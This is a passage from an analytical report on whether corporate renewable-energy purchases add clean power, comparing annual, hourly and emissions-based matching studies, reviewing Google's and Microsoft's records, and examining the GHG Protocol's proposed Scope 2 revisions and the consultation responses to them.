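The 41% in the last row is the voluntary market's share of all non-hydropower renewable sales over the decade. A few figures differ slightly because of rounding.

The 530 million MWh under contract make up between 56% and 79% of the total in the second column, and they are included by assumption. O'Shaughnessy defends the assumption by arguing that developers strongly prefer fixed revenue, that companies are often willing to offer it, and that most companies would not sign a power contract without a voluntary market for renewable energy. These are good reasons to believe that certificates motivate buyers and that contracts help developers, but they don't show whether another customer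 would have signed.

The amount of electricity under contract is less disputed. Over the decade, output from plants with voluntary contracts grew by about 104 million MWh, which was 23% of the growth of about 453 million MWh in all American wind and solar output. In 2023, voluntary contracts covered about 34% of new renewable capacity away from customers' own sites.

The supply response of 2 to 3 comes from a 2011 working paper on the certificates that state law requires suppliers to buy. It estimated that a 1% rise in their price led to a 2.7% rise in renewable supply. Developers can expect legally required demand to last, but Brander (2025), who wrote the Edinburgh critique of O'Shaughnessy's study, argues that investors discount voluntary certificates because future prices are so uncertain, and will respond to them less. He adds that queues for grid connections and shortages of transmission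 lines have probably made supply less responsive since 2011. If the response were 0.5, the same certificate prices would account for only about 2–3% of all deployment.

The result also depends on a few years of high certificate prices. Prices jumped in 2021, and using the 2014–2020 average instead lowers the share of deployment outside state mandates from 17–43% to 7–19%.

The table also seems to use percentage increases as shares of the total. If extra revenue leads developers to build 43% more than they otherwise would, the extra plants make up 30% of the new total (43 out of 143), but O'Shaughnessy's calculation attributes 43% to certificates. Correcting this would change the range for certificate income alone from 7–18% of all deployment to about 6–12%.

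Brander's objection that the method assumes its conclusion is hard to answer, because the framework rules out a result of zero. O'Shaughnessy acknowledges a related limit in a table comparing research methods, where he describes his own as "not suitable for analysis of additionality". His estimate is best read as a rough measure of how much of the industry's growth relied on voluntary buyers' money, under optimistic assumptions about how developers respond to it.

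Brander also questions whether 7% makes the voluntary market a "key component" of the energy transition, as O'Shaughnessy calls it. He criticises O'Shaughnessy for leaving out econometric studies, which look for the effect of demand in data on what developers built. O'Shaughnessy mentions that approach only in a footnote, where he doubts it can work in this market.

### What national and county data show

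*Factors affecting the evolution of renewable electricity generating capacities* (Hamburger and Harangozó, 2018) tested whether consumer demand was linked to new renewable capacity, using data from 30 European countries for 2009 to 2016. The study compared the capacity each country added in a year with conditions the year before, including electricity prices, income and government support, and allowed for geography. It measured consumer demand by the share of electricity not covered by a guarantee of origin or similar record. A low share meant that many customers were choosing where their power came from.

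Demand made no statistically significant difference, but government support did. Countries that guaranteed renewable generators a fixed price or a premium added about 1,700 MW a year more than other countries, which is roughly twice the average country's annual additions.

The failure to find an effect of demand is weaker evidence than it sounds. Within the margin of error, a country with certificates for all its electricity might have added anywhere from about 1,200 MW a year less to 600 MW a year more than a country with none. The measure can also miss plants built across a border. When a German supplier buys certificates from Norway, the money goes to Norway, so any new plant it pays for might not be built in Germany.

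PPAs are easier to locate because each contract is tied to a particular plant. Backstrom and colleagues matched more than 5,000 American wind and solar PPAs to the counties where the plants stood, and followed generating capacity in 2,313 counties from 1990 to 2021. They compared each county with itself over time and removed the effect of changes that affected the whole country in the same year, such as a new federal tax credit. They also adjusted for state mandates, gas prices, income and population. Brander is one of the four researchers, and the software company Salesforce funded the work with an unrestricted grant.

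The table shows how many megawatts of capacity a county gained for each megawatt under a PPA. Non-utility buyers include companies, universities and public bodies. Joint projects have both utility and non-utility buyers.

| Buyer | All renewables | Solar | Wind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-utility | 1.57 | 1.58 | 1.10 |
| Utility | 1.39 | 2.29 | 0.92 |
| Joint | 1.35 | 1.89 | 0.91 |

If a 100 MW solar farm opens under a PPA, the county has 100 MW more solar whether or not the contract made any difference, so simple counting would produce a result of one. Backstrom and colleagues call this relationship "mechanical" and treat only the excess over one as a sign of additional building. Across all buyers and technologies, the figure was 1.50, with a margin of error that reaches almost down to one. For solar contracts, it was clearly above one for every kind of buyer, while for wind contracts it was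 not clearly above one for any of them.

A first solar farm could well make later ones easier to build. It may justify a new transmission line, or give local officials practice in approving such projects. But developers may have moved into the same sunny counties at the same time, some with PPAs and some without. The contract data come from regulatory filings and news reports, so they miss PPAs that never became public, and those could produce the same pattern.

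The wind result is just as hard to interpret. The county gained one megawatt for each megawatt under contract, whether the PPA made the wind farm possible or the developer would have built it anyway. To tell these cases apart, researchers would need to know about projects that failed to find a buyer, which Backstrom and colleagues could not observe. They warn against concluding that every megawatt under a corporate PPA is additional and recommend that companies report the effects of PPAs outside their emissions inventories.

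Comparing counties also hides some displacement. If a contract for a solar farm in one Texas county makes a planned farm in the next county unprofitable, only the first county gains a plant. The contract looks like a success even though Texas has no more solar power than it would have had without the contract.

### Would somebody else have signed?

Nearly all the large renewable capacity that opened in 2023 had a long-term contract. This is strong evidence that developers cannot easily do without one, although some critics of corporate purchasing argue that wind and solar power are now so cheap that developers would build the same plants anyway. NREL (2024), a US government energy laboratory, points out that many power-system models include only costs and leave out the risk to investors.

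The Clean Energy Buyers Association (CEBA), which represents large corporate buyers, makes a similar reply in *Corporate Demand Drives Clean Energy* (2025). It argues that a virtual PPA exists mainly to protect a developer from swings in the wholesale price, a risk that a cheaper turbine doesn't remove. For the report, CEBA commissioned the analytics company REsurety to study 251 wind and solar projects on three American grids. Virtual PPAs reduced the risk of financial stress by 80% in Texas and 90% on the other two grids, and certificates reduced it by about 30%, according to Power Peak Digest's *Corporate buyers drive US clean energy growth, report finds*. These results support the idea that some contract is necessary, but they don't show that it had to come from a corporate buyer. Utility Dive quotes the report's admission that nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise.

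Another buyer, often a utility, might have signed instead of the company. Most long-term power contracts are still with utilities and other electricity suppliers. O'Shaughnessy doubts that they could replace corporate buyers at the same speed and scale, and he has some evidence that companies offer better terms. In data on 1,004 wind and solar projects with physical PPAs, 73% of the contracts with voluntary buyers had a fixed price, compared with 56% of those with electricity suppliers.

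The locations of the plants are mixed evidence on whether voluntary buyers got them built. About 72% of the renewable power that these buyers bought in 2023 came from 23 states without binding renewable mandates, where utilities have no legal duty to buy it instead. But more than half of all voluntary supply came from Kansas, Oklahoma and Texas, where building costs are low and developers have the best chance of finding another buyer.

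A contract can also get a plant built sooner. If a utility would otherwise have signed with the 100 MW wind farm two years later, the company's PPA gave the grid two extra years of output, or 700,000 MWh. The company, however, will claim 5.25 million MWh over its 15-year contract.

A corporate contract may lead to a solar farm that would not otherwise have been built and still displace another developer's project, because a region has room for only so many solar farms and transmission connections. The computer models that found little effect from annual matching account for this displacement.

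O'Shaughnessy objects that these models predict with too much certainty which plants markets would build on their own. In practice, developers face permit disputes, local opposition, supply problems and long waits for a grid connection. E3 (2024), an energy consultancy, also examined how well the models represent financing risk. If few other projects are ready to go ahead, a corporate contract displaces less. But scarce grid connections can also increase displacement. If the corporate project takes the last space on a transmission line, another developer has to wait for a new line, even if it has good financing.

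Contracts are therefore most likely to add a plant where the grid has spare room and developers have few other customers, but most corporate buyers have signed elsewhere. Companies signed PPAs for a record 46 gigawatts of wind and solar in 2023, nearly 80% of it in Europe and the Americas, according to Turner, Rix and colleagues (2024), in *The Corporate Catalyst*. According to the study, these deals are concentrated in advanced economies that often already give renewable developers other ways to sell their power. This suggests that much of the corporate buyers' money has gone where developers needed it least. Amazon commissioned the study, which argues that companies should be able to count purchases in poorer countries towards their climate claims.

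## Matching clean electricity to use hour by hour

A company can sign contracts for enough wind and solar power to cover its yearly use and still run on coal or gas every calm night. The contracts may also displace other developers' projects. Hourly matching is a stricter promise meant to fix both problems. The buyer must find clean electricity for each hour of its use, normally on the same grid, including the hours when clean power is scarce.

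In 2020, Google set a goal of matching the electricity use of all its data centres and campuses with clean power, hour by hour, by 2030. Microsoft later promised to cover all its electricity use with zero-carbon purchases at all times by the same year. Both goals allow nuclear power, which RE100 excludes. Riepin and Brown (2023) list a Californian power supplier and the city of Des Moines, Iowa, among the other buyers with such a goal, and count more than 135 signatories to an international compact that promotes hourly matching.

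### The hourly score

The hourly score is the share of a buyer's electricity use that clean supply covers in the hour when the use happens:

hourly score = Σ min(useₕ, cleanₕ) / Σ useₕ

Hourly matching counts the smaller of the electricity used and the clean electricity generated in each hour, so a surplus at noon can't offset a shortfall after dark. For example, if a data centre uses 50 MWh every hour and has a contract with a solar farm, some of its use goes unmatched once the farm's output falls below 50 MWh an hour in the afternoon.

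| MWh | Hour 1 | Hour 2 | Hour 3 | Hour 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| Clean supply bought | 80 | 70 | 30 | 20 | 200 |
| Clean supply that counts in its hour | 50 | 50 | 30 | 20 | 150 |

Annual matching compares only the totals, 200 MWh of clean electricity and 200 MWh of use, and gives 100%. Hourly matching doesn't count the 50 MWh of surplus in the first two hours, so the score is 150/200, or 75%. *System-level Impacts of Voluntary Carbon-free Electricity Procurement Strategies*, a working paper by Xu, Ricks and colleagues that *Joule* published in 2024, uses a four-hour example with the same two results.

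Google's own method gives higher scores because it also counts the clean share of the power the buyer draws from the grid. If the grid was 40% clean in hours 3 and 4, the 50 MWh shortfall would include 20 clean MWh, and the data centre would score 85%. A buyer on a clean grid therefore scores high even before buying any clean power. In Riepin and Brown's model of Ireland in 2025, companies that bought no clean power scored 54%, and companies that matched annually scored 83%.

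Few customers seem to know that annual matching does not line up generation with use in real time. Malissard and Bertrand (2026), in *Literature Review on the Consequential Effects of Matching Rules*, describe an experiment by Bösch and Blaschke in which 46.1% of people accepted a surcharge for green electricity. Among people who learned about the mismatch, only 39.2% accepted it. Households would not pay significantly more for hourly certificates than for ordinary green electricity, partly because they assumed that suppliers already matched in real time. Demand for hourly matching comes mainly from companies and institutions that want their claims to withstand scrutiny.

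### What the purchases do to the rest of the grid

The hourly score describes what a company bought. To estimate how the purchases changed emissions, researchers use capacity-expansion models, the kind of computer model behind the dispute over certificates. Such a model finds the cheapest mix of power plants, batteries and transmission lines for a future year and how much each plant runs in every hour, within limits such as state law and the number of good wind sites. Researchers estimate the effect of a matching rule as the difference in total emissions between a run with the buyers and a run without them.

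Xu and colleagues modelled the western United States in 2030 in more than 600 cases. In the main cases, customers who made up 10% or 25% of commercial and industrial demand, in either California or Wyoming and Colorado, followed one of three rules: annual matching, emissions matching, or hourly matching with a target between 84% and 100%. They could buy only from new plants in their own part of the grid. This made the test fairer to annual matching than if the model had followed usual practice, where a company can buy certificates from an old or distant plant.

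It still had little or no effect on emissions. Buyers in California mostly bought solar power, and those in Wyoming and Colorado mostly bought wind, because these were the cheapest sources. Independent developers then built less solar and wind, and coal and gas plants ran as before. Buyers paid no premium, which suggests that the solar and wind plants never needed their support. The exception was California at 25% participation, where emissions fell slightly and buyers paid a premium of $4 per MWh.

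In the model, hourly matching cut emissions in all the main cases. Buyers could not meet their evening demand with solar alone, so they added batteries and some wind and geothermal power. As the target approached 100%, they also bought multi-day storage and gas plants with carbon capture, which nobody built otherwise. In California, where the wholesale cost was about $34 per MWh, an 84% target added $8 and a 100% target added as much as $27. In Wyoming and Colorado, which have excellent wind, the premium ranged from about $1 to $15.

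The table shows what buyers paid for each tonne of carbon dioxide they avoided. The last column assumes a law that requires 80% of the region's electricity to be clean. Without the law, the market would have reached 74%.

| Rule | California | Wyoming and Colorado | Either region, with the 80% law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual matching | No effect at 10% participation; $180 at 25% | No effect | $10–40 |
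| Emissions matching | No effect at 10% participation; $140 at 25% | No effect | $10–60 |
| Hourly matching at 100% | $70–80 | $20–40 | $20–100 |

The law reverses the ranking because it makes certificates scarce. If the region has more clean electricity than the law requires, a company can buy certificates from the surplus without adding any clean power. ESIG's *System-Level Impacts of Voluntary Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement Strategies* (2023), a written Q&A about the study, reports a certificate supply in the modelled West equal to 43% of electricity demand, while state laws called for about 34%. If the law requires more clean electricity than the market would build, every certificate a company retires must come from generation beyond the legal requirement, and annual matching adds clean power at the lowest cost.

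The surplus came partly from the generous federal tax credits of 2022. Congress cut back the credits for wind and solar power in 2025, so annual matching may now do somewhat more than the model showed. Malissard and Bertrand review a study of the continental United States, Gagnon and Brown (2026), that compared different policy assumptions. Annual matching had almost no effect on emissions on average assuming supportive policies, and a more visible effect assuming conservative incentives and renewable costs. The effect became particularly significant only once buyers made up around 25% of commercial and industrial demand.

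A company can score 100% on hourly matching and still cause emissions. In Wyoming and Colorado, each megawatt-hour used caused more than 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions, but matching it hourly at 100% avoided as little as 0.2 tonnes, because buyers had taken the best local sites for clean power and other customers had to use coal and gas instead. A data centre there that uses 100,000 MWh a year could report a score of 100% and still raise emissions by more than 20,000 tonnes a year.

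Buyers can also meet an hourly target by buying far more wind power than they use. In one test, Xu and colleagues let buyers sell unlimited surplus, and those in Wyoming and Colorado contracted for more than five times the electricity they used. That covered their demand even when the turbines produced a fifth of their usual output. The surplus went to other customers and displaced other wind farms, so the emissions cut almost disappeared. The study's main cases avoid this by capping the surplus at 20% of yearly use for a 100% target. A real coalition would need a similar limit, or enough members that the grid could not absorb everyone's surplus.

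Google paid for part of this research, and one of the researchers, Jesse Jenkins, advises and part-owns a geothermal company, whose industry would gain if more buyers matched clean electricity to their use hour by hour. The team kept full editorial control and published its code and data. Its cost estimates are somewhat optimistic, because the modelled buyers pool all their purchases and know every hour's weather and their own demand in advance. Real companies can't predict either that precisely, and most buy alone.

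### Why annual matching did better in Europe

Riepin and Brown ran a similar experiment on a 37-zone model of the European grid. Buyers who made up 10% of commercial and industrial demand in Ireland, Germany, Poland or western Denmark chose between annual and hourly matching in 2025 or 2030. They too had to buy from new plants in their own zone. A grant from Google supported Riepin.

Annual matching worked far better in Germany than in the American West. In the 2025 case, it cut German emissions by 11.1 million tonnes a year, almost 80% of what full hourly matching could achieve (up to 14 million tonnes). Hourly matching cut emissions more than annual matching only above a certain target, which was about 85% in Ireland.

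The cost of hourly matching depended on how close buyers tried to get to 100%. In Ireland in 2025, a target of 90–95% cost slightly more than annual matching. A 98% target cost 54% more, and going from 98% to 100% roughly doubled the cost. Covering a constant demand of 220 MW took 1.3 gigawatts of wind and solar under annual matching, but up to 4 gigawatts, plus batteries, under full hourly matching. Most of that capacity is there to cover a few weeks with little wind or sun. The premium for 100% matching dropped to 42% with cheap underground hydrogen storage, and to 15% with gas plants that capture their carbon. Those technologies are not yet for sale at scale, so the lower premiums rest on assumptions about future prices.

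Studies of annual matching seem to disagree mostly because only some of their models let other developers respond to the buyers. In *Impact Accounting and Hourly Matching*, a 2025 review for the non-profit WattTime, Christian and Steinsultz point out that Riepin and Brown first work out what the grid would build without the buyers, then add the buyers' plants on top. Under this method, a corporate solar farm cannot crowd out another developer's project, so every purchase is additional by definition. Xu and colleagues work out both sets of plants together, so the buyers' plants can displace others. The real effect probably lies between the two results. Developers do respond to low midday prices, but the delays O'Shaughnessy describes probably make them slower to respond than Xu and colleagues assume.

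Even in the European model, the advantage of hourly matching grew as the grid got cleaner. In Ireland in 2030, hourly matching cut emissions by up to 0.4 million tonnes a year and annual matching by 0.2 million. Another solar farm is worth less on a grid that already has plenty of solar power at noon, whereas power on a still evening keeps its value. But the absolute effect shrinks everywhere as grids get cleaner. Full hourly matching avoided 572 kilograms of carbon dioxide per MWh in Poland in 2025 but less than 4 kilograms in western Denmark in 2030, where hardly any fossil power was left to replace.

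*System Effects of Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement* (Bistline, Blanford and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to the whole United States, divided into 16 regions. According to Malissard and Bertrand, with 10% of commercial and industrial demand taking part, annual matching with new local plants cut emissions by 1 million tonnes a year and hourly matching cut them by 42 million. EPRI, a research institute for the power industry, reports a smaller gap in *System Effects of 24/7 Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement*, a summary of closely related modelling. There, annual matching had 13–38% of the effect of hourly matching.

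Bistline and colleagues also found a much wider range of costs than earlier studies. The premium for hourly matching ran from $11 to $63 per MWh nationally, depending on the scenario, and from $1 to $130 across regions. If a coalition set the same hourly target for every member, meeting it would therefore cost a company in a windy state very little and one in a region with poor wind and sun a great deal.

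### Do the plants have to be new?

In the American and European models above, buyers who match hourly have to buy from new plants, local plants or both. Malissard and Bertrand reviewed the four main peer-reviewed studies and found that none had tested hourly matching on its own, so the good results could come from the hourly rule, the requirement to buy from new plants, or the two together.

*Hourly matching without additionality has little to no impact on emissions reductions* (Steinsultz, 2025) models Europe in 2030, with buyers who make up 25% of commercial and industrial demand matching their electricity use hour by hour. These buyers could use certificates from plants of any age. Emissions did not fall at all with matching targets up to 90%. With a 100% target, they fell by 4 million tonnes a year, compared with the 62 million tonnes caused by the buyers' electricity use.

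The reason is that Europe in 2030 will have plenty of nuclear, hydroelectric and wind power at nearly every hour. Supporters of hourly matching expect certificates for a still winter evening to become expensive, which would pay for batteries and other plants that can supply power then. That only happens if buyers want more certificates for that hour than existing plants can issue. In the model they almost never did, so buyers of hourly certificates, like those who bought from the Norwegian dam, took over claims to power that would have been generated anyway.

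Requiring new plants did not solve the problem by itself. If buyers could still count the clean share of ordinary grid power, as Google's method does, hourly matching had a significant effect only at 100%. If they could count only their own new plants, emissions fell at every target, but a 100% target cost more than €120 billion, which Christian and Steinsultz put at about ten times the cost of the version that allows old plants. A rule-setter who wants a real effect therefore has to decide how closely in time generation must match use, how new the plants must be, and how much of the grid's own clean power counts. The cheap choice on any of these can cancel out the others.

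WattTime has an interest in this result because it campaigns for emissions matching, the main rival to hourly matching. But researchers on the other side have reached the same conclusion. In 2023, Wilson Ricks, one of the two lead researchers on the western US study, and colleagues found that hourly matching for American hydrogen producers lost all its effect without new plants.

An age limit on plants can also make annual matching more effective. Gagnon and Brown compared annual matching with and without certificates from plants more than 15 years old, roughly the limit RE100 now applies. Excluding these plants led to more new clean generation, and the effect began at lower levels of participation because buyers used up the spare certificates sooner.

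### Buying where the grid is dirtiest

Emissions matching is based on the idea that a megawatt-hour of clean power avoids more carbon dioxide on some grids than on others. Suppose a data centre uses 100,000 MWh a year on a grid where each extra megawatt-hour causes 0.3 tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 30,000 tonnes in total. If it pays for a solar farm on a coal-heavy grid where each megawatt-hour avoids 0.9 tonnes, about 33,000 MWh a year is enough to cancel its emissions. Amazon, Meta, Salesforce and General Motors have said they want to use this approach.

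The calculation needs a marginal emissions rate, which is the change in total emissions when someone uses or supplies a little more power at a given time and place. *Catalyzing System-level Decarbonization* (Avila, He and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Meta employees, uses a three-point network to show how much the place can matter. In its example, a data centre draws power from a clean plant and a fossil plant that emits 0.9 tonnes per MWh, and the line from the clean plant is full. Because of the way power spreads over connected lines, serving one more megawatt at the data centre takes two more from the fossil plant and one less from the clean plant. The marginal rate at the data centre is therefore 1.8 tonnes per MWh, twice the fossil plant's own rate, which an average for the whole grid would not show.

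Christian and Steinsultz argue for emissions matching in a review funded partly by Apple and Meta. They cite estimates based on United Nations data that a new renewable plant avoids an average of 345 kilograms of carbon dioxide per MWh in industrialised countries, but 979 kilograms in the 10% of countries with the dirtiest grids. In their own model of global purchases, a budget of about $4.6 billion avoids 45 million tonnes a year if companies match hourly near their own sites, and 211 million if they buy wherever that avoids the most emissions. In the second case, much of the money would go to countries such as India, Indonesia and Pakistan.

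They also report a 2024 study by He and colleagues of large electricity customers in five American grid areas. In that study, emissions matching cost $4.70 to $7.60 per MWh and $13 per tonne avoided, while hourly matching cost $68 to $181 per MWh and $77 to $161 per tonne.

Even if hourly matching worked as well as its supporters hope, its higher cost could keep companies out of a voluntary coalition. The models of Xu and colleagues and of Riepin and Brown fix the number of buyers in advance, but Christian and Steinsultz let it fall as the price rises. In their model, once a 10% higher price drives away about 2% of demand, full hourly matching avoids less carbon in total than annual matching with purchases from anywhere in the country. This is a good objection to a strict rule for everybody, but a weaker one to a strict rule for a few rich companies that have already volunteered.

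Emissions matching is weak because the clean power a buyer pays for can displace other clean power. Xu and colleagues compared it with the other two rules and found that it did no better than annual matching. A common method estimates avoided emissions by multiplying each purchase by the short-run marginal emissions rate, which assumes that the set of power plants stays fixed. If a gas plant would turn down when a solar farm produces a little more, the method credits the solar farm with avoiding gas emissions. Over several years, however, the farm may mainly stop another developer from building a similar one. In the study's model of California, gas plants often set the rate even around midday, so solar power looked like a good purchase although it mostly displaced other solar power.

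He and colleagues also used short-run rates, so their low cost per tonne leaves out this effect. According to WattTime's review, corporate projects do not compete with other developers' projects in their study or in WattTime's own American and global cost comparisons. The large advantage of emissions matching in those comparisons therefore depends on the assumption that the purchases are additional.

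Xu and colleagues did not test emissions matching under its most favorable conditions either, because their buyers could only buy nearby, and its supporters expect most of the benefit to come from building elsewhere. None of the studies in WattTime's review tested purchases on distant, dirty grids while also allowing other developers to respond. Displacement is probably less of a problem where developers struggle to find any customer, as they do in many of the countries WattTime has in mind.

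Choosing the right place is difficult, though. EPRI's *System Impacts of 24/7 Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement and "Emissionality" Strategies* reports that the regions with the highest emissions today are not always those where a new plant avoids the most. The ranking of American regions changed depending on whether the modellers used historical averages, short-run rates or long-run rates, which allow for plants that companies build or close in response. A company needs the long-run rate but can only model it, while it can observe historical averages and estimate short-run rates.

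### Data centres and the plants around them

Real data could in principle settle some of this. Golden and colleagues, whose model ranked certificates, PPAs and on-site plants, also studied the grid around data centres that train and run AI models. They start from a "timing wedge", the electricity a company uses in hours when its clean supply falls short. In the four-hour example above, it is 50 MWh.

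Data centre owners do not publish training dates, so Golden and colleagues used the release dates of large models such as GPT-3 and Llama 2. Using 35.6 million hourly records from American fossil-fuel plants, they compared plants within 20 miles of AI data centres with plants elsewhere, before and after each release. This difference-in-differences method attributes any extra change near the data centres to the AI model. Two months after a release, a nearby generator produced 5.2 MWh more per hour than expected, or about 2% of an average generator's output. Two months before the release, it produced 6.3 MWh more, which they attribute to training. They also estimate that wholesale prices rose by up to 25% in the most affected zone, and that customers near AI data centres had 0.5 to 1 more power cuts a year.

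These results provide little evidence about annual matching, because they compare places with and without AI activity, and nearly all the companies involved matched annually throughout. No group in the data matched hourly, so the data can't show whether a different kind of purchase would have kept the fossil plants from running more. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether certificates, PPAs or on-site plants lead to different amounts of new capacity.

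The estimates of AI's effect are also shaky. A difference-in-differences comparison is valid only if both groups of plants were on the same trend before the event. A rise before a model's release would normally suggest they were not, but Golden and colleagues treat it as evidence of training. They report no significant difference in earlier trends, which is hard to reconcile with the statistically significant effect they report two months before release. They had verified training details for only four models. In the wider sample, a data centre growing quickly for other reasons could produce the same pattern.

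The price estimate also conflicts with the paper's own results table. The paper's formula divides the rise in demand by the supply elasticity, which measures how much more generators produce when prices rise. The table gives an elasticity of about 32 for the zone with the 25% price rise, so demand there would have had to grow by roughly 800%. Either the table reports something other than an elasticity or the price effect is wrong.

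Golden and colleagues put most weight on the finding that power quality worsened around data centres without their own generators and improved around the few that had them. Their theory predicts this for on-site renewable plants with storage, but the data record only whether a site can generate power, not what fuel it uses. Only 87 sites could generate power, against 12,401 that could not, and the owners of those 87 may have chosen places with better grids. The study gives decent reason to think that AI data centres make nearby fossil plants run more, but it can't show which purchasing rule would stop that.

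### Google's and Microsoft's records

Google has matched its annual electricity use with renewable purchases for nine years in a row, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. Google put its worldwide score for hourly matching much lower, at 66% for 2024, up from 64% the year before. Even that score includes the clean share of ordinary grid power. Some sites score higher, such as the data centre in Mesa, Arizona, which Google says runs on 86% clean electricity, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026).

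Google's electricity use rose by 37% in 2025, while its Scope 1 and 2 emissions fell by 2%, according to ESG Today's *Google Cuts Operational Emissions, But Says Moonshot Climate Goals “Getting Harder”*. New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* puts the increase in electricity use at 39%. Scope 1 and 2 make up only about a fifth of Google's emissions. The other 80% is Scope 3, the emissions of suppliers and others outside the company, which rose by 25% as Google built data centres and bought hardware for them, ESG Dive reports.

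Growth at this rate makes an hourly goal much harder to reach. Suppose a company uses 100 MWh and has a score of 66%. If its use grows by 37%, it needs another 24 MWh of clean power at the right hours to keep the same score, and its unmatched use still grows from 34 MWh to 47 MWh. Google signed agreements for 12 gigawatts of new clean energy in 2025, according to New Project Media. But a plant takes years to build, and a contract doesn't raise the score until the plant is running.

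In July 2026, Google still listed round-the-clock carbon-free energy by 2030 among its targets, though it wrote in its 2026 environmental report that its climate goals are "getting harder" to reach. It also began using hourly certificates in 2025, according to the trade publication Trellis. These record the hour in which a plant generated the power, so an outsider with access to Google's hourly electricity use could check its matching score.

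Microsoft's progress towards its hourly goal is harder to judge. Annual totals don't show how closely its purchases match its use hour by hour, and RE100 could not confirm even its annual claim. In its 2025 sustainability report, Microsoft said its energy use was 168% above the 2020 level and its total emissions were 23.4% above it.

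## Who sets the rules for clean-energy claims

Google's clean-energy purchases cover all of its electricity use when matched by the year, but only about two-thirds when matched by the hour. The GHG Protocol's rules determine which method counts for Google's official emissions figures. According to World Resources Institute's *WRI Welcomes New Principles for Good Governance in Corporate Standards* (2026), 97% of S&P 500 companies reporting to CDP use these rules. The Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi) relies on them when it approves climate targets, and the European Union and California are building them into disclosure laws. A rule change could therefore raise a company's reported emissions from zero to thousands of tonnes even if no power plant ran differently.

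### Who runs and funds GHG Protocol

GHG Protocol is a private body hosted and staffed by the World Resources Institute, an environmental non-profit, and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development, a business association. *Governing the Greenhouse Gas Protocol* (Cullenward, 2026) explains how it makes a rule. A technical working group of outside experts develops proposals, which an 11-member Independent Standards Board must approve by a two-thirds majority. A Steering Committee, also with 11 members, then checks only that everyone followed the procedure. The board is supposed to put scientific integrity first, ahead of climate impact and feasibility.

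Cullenward counted five board members from business and finance, including employees of Samsung Electronics, Dow and LEGO. Another four were academics or researchers, two came from government or standard-setting, and no board member worked for an environmental group. Eight of the Steering Committee's members came from business and finance, and none were scientists. Cullenward sat on the board himself and had a complaint pending against the organisation, but he based the count on published biographies, so others can check it.

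Companies also help fund the GHG Protocol. Its *Funders* page lists Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce as current funders, and Amazon and Walmart as recent ones. McDonnell (2025) reported in *Tech giants clash over how to measure their carbon footprint* that Amazon and Meta opposed Google over the Scope 2 rules. Another funder, Constellation, owns nuclear plants, whose steady output would be worth more if buyers had to match their electricity use with clean power in every hour.

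These disagreements make it harder for any one funder to get its way. But households and small firms have no comparable say, even though they are left with the dirtier residual mix when large buyers claim the clean power.

### What GHG Protocol proposed in October 2025

About 45 experts spent two years on the proposed Scope 2 revisions. The board voted 10 to 1 in July 2025 to put them out for comment, according to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Standard Advances* (2025). The consultation ran from 20 October 2025 to 31 January 2026.

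Under the current guidance, companies should match certificates to their electricity use "as close as possible" in time, which in practice allows annual matching. The proposal would have required large organisations to match hourly. It also added a deliverability rule, under which the clean plant has to be in a region that could plausibly supply the buyer, such as the same pricing zone.

The data centre in the earlier four-hour example used 200 MWh and bought as much solar power, but only 150 MWh of that matched its use hour by hour. Today it can report zero market-based emissions. Under the proposal, it would have to apply the residual mix to the other 50 MWh it used, or a fossil-fuel figure if no residual mix were available. At 0.4 tonnes per MWh, roughly what a gas plant emits, it would report 20 tonnes. If the solar farm were on a grid that couldn't supply the data centre, none of the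 purchase would count and it would report 80 tonnes.

Several measures were meant to make this easier. Organisations below a size threshold could keep matching annually, and GHG Protocol designed the exemptions to cover most organisations. A large company without hourly data could use a load profile, a standard estimate of when a customer of its kind uses power. A legacy clause would let companies keep counting long-term contracts they had signed. Without one, a company that signed a 15-year PPA with a distant wind farm under the old rules could lose the claim it had paid for.

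The proposal did not require buyers to use new plants, so the data centre could still report zero if it bought matching certificates from a nearby dam that opened in 1965. Three WattTime employees and three academics and consultants, including Brander and Bjørn, objected to this in the *Scientific Accuracy Complaint Against the Greenhouse Gas Protocol’s Proposed Scope 2 Update* (2026), which GHG Protocol published with its reply. They argued that GHG Protocol had justified the proposal with studies in which buyers also had to buy from new plants, but had left that condition out of the proposal.

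The objection is strong because modelling suggests that hourly matching does little when buyers can use old plants. The complaint also shows that a rule requiring new plants is workable. To qualify for the American tax credit for clean hydrogen, producers generally need electricity from plants less than 36 months old, and the EU's hydrogen rules require new, unsubsidised plants. The board's chair, Alexander Bassen, replied that the working group and the board would consider the issue, but he could not discuss details during the revision.

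### Who answered the consultation

Nearly 1,100 people and organisations from 56 countries responded to the consultation, according to GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026). Companies, industry groups and consultants made up 62%, and non-profits and academics 13%. About 70% of responses came from Europe and North America, and only seven came from sub-Saharan Africa.

Corporate buyers had organised early. In September 2025, CEBA, the corporate buyers' association, complained to GHG Protocol that the working group under-represented buyers (Groves, 2025). A week after the consultation opened, CEBA published a toolkit to help its members prepare their answers.

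Survey respondents rated the hourly matching requirement from 1 to 5. In the table, support means a 4 or 5 and opposition means a 1 or 2.

| Respondents | Ratings | Support | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 429 | 12% | 82% |
| Industry groups | 76 | 12% | 82% |
| Consultants | 81 | 33% | 59% |
| Energy suppliers and utilities | 81 | 26% | 62% |
| Non-profits and civil society | 71 | 49% | 45% |
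| Academics and researchers | 31 | 48% | 45% |
| Government institutions | 14 | 21% | 71% |
| Data and software providers | 21 | 81% | 19% |
| All respondents | 909 | 22% | 70% |

Companies and industry groups gave more than half the ratings, so they pulled the total down. But even among everyone else, a little over half opposed the proposal and a little over a third supported it. Support was higher in Europe (30%) than in North America (16%), perhaps because some European markets already have better hourly data.

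The ratings are better evidence of who expects to gain or lose than of whether the rule would work. Companies would have to pay for hourly matching, and software providers could sell the tools for it. Respondents who expected larger increases in cost and effort were less likely to support the rule. Tim Mohin, GHG Protocol's chief executive, told Trellis that a plurality of respondents wanted a more rigorous standard. They may want more rigour in general, but most respondents didn't want this version of it.

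Among supporters, 96% said hourly matching would better reflect how the grid works, for example by stopping companies from claiming to use solar power at night. Among opponents, 87% feared it would discourage voluntary purchases worldwide, 86% objected to the administrative burden, and 84% wanted it to be optional.

### More buyers or better purchases

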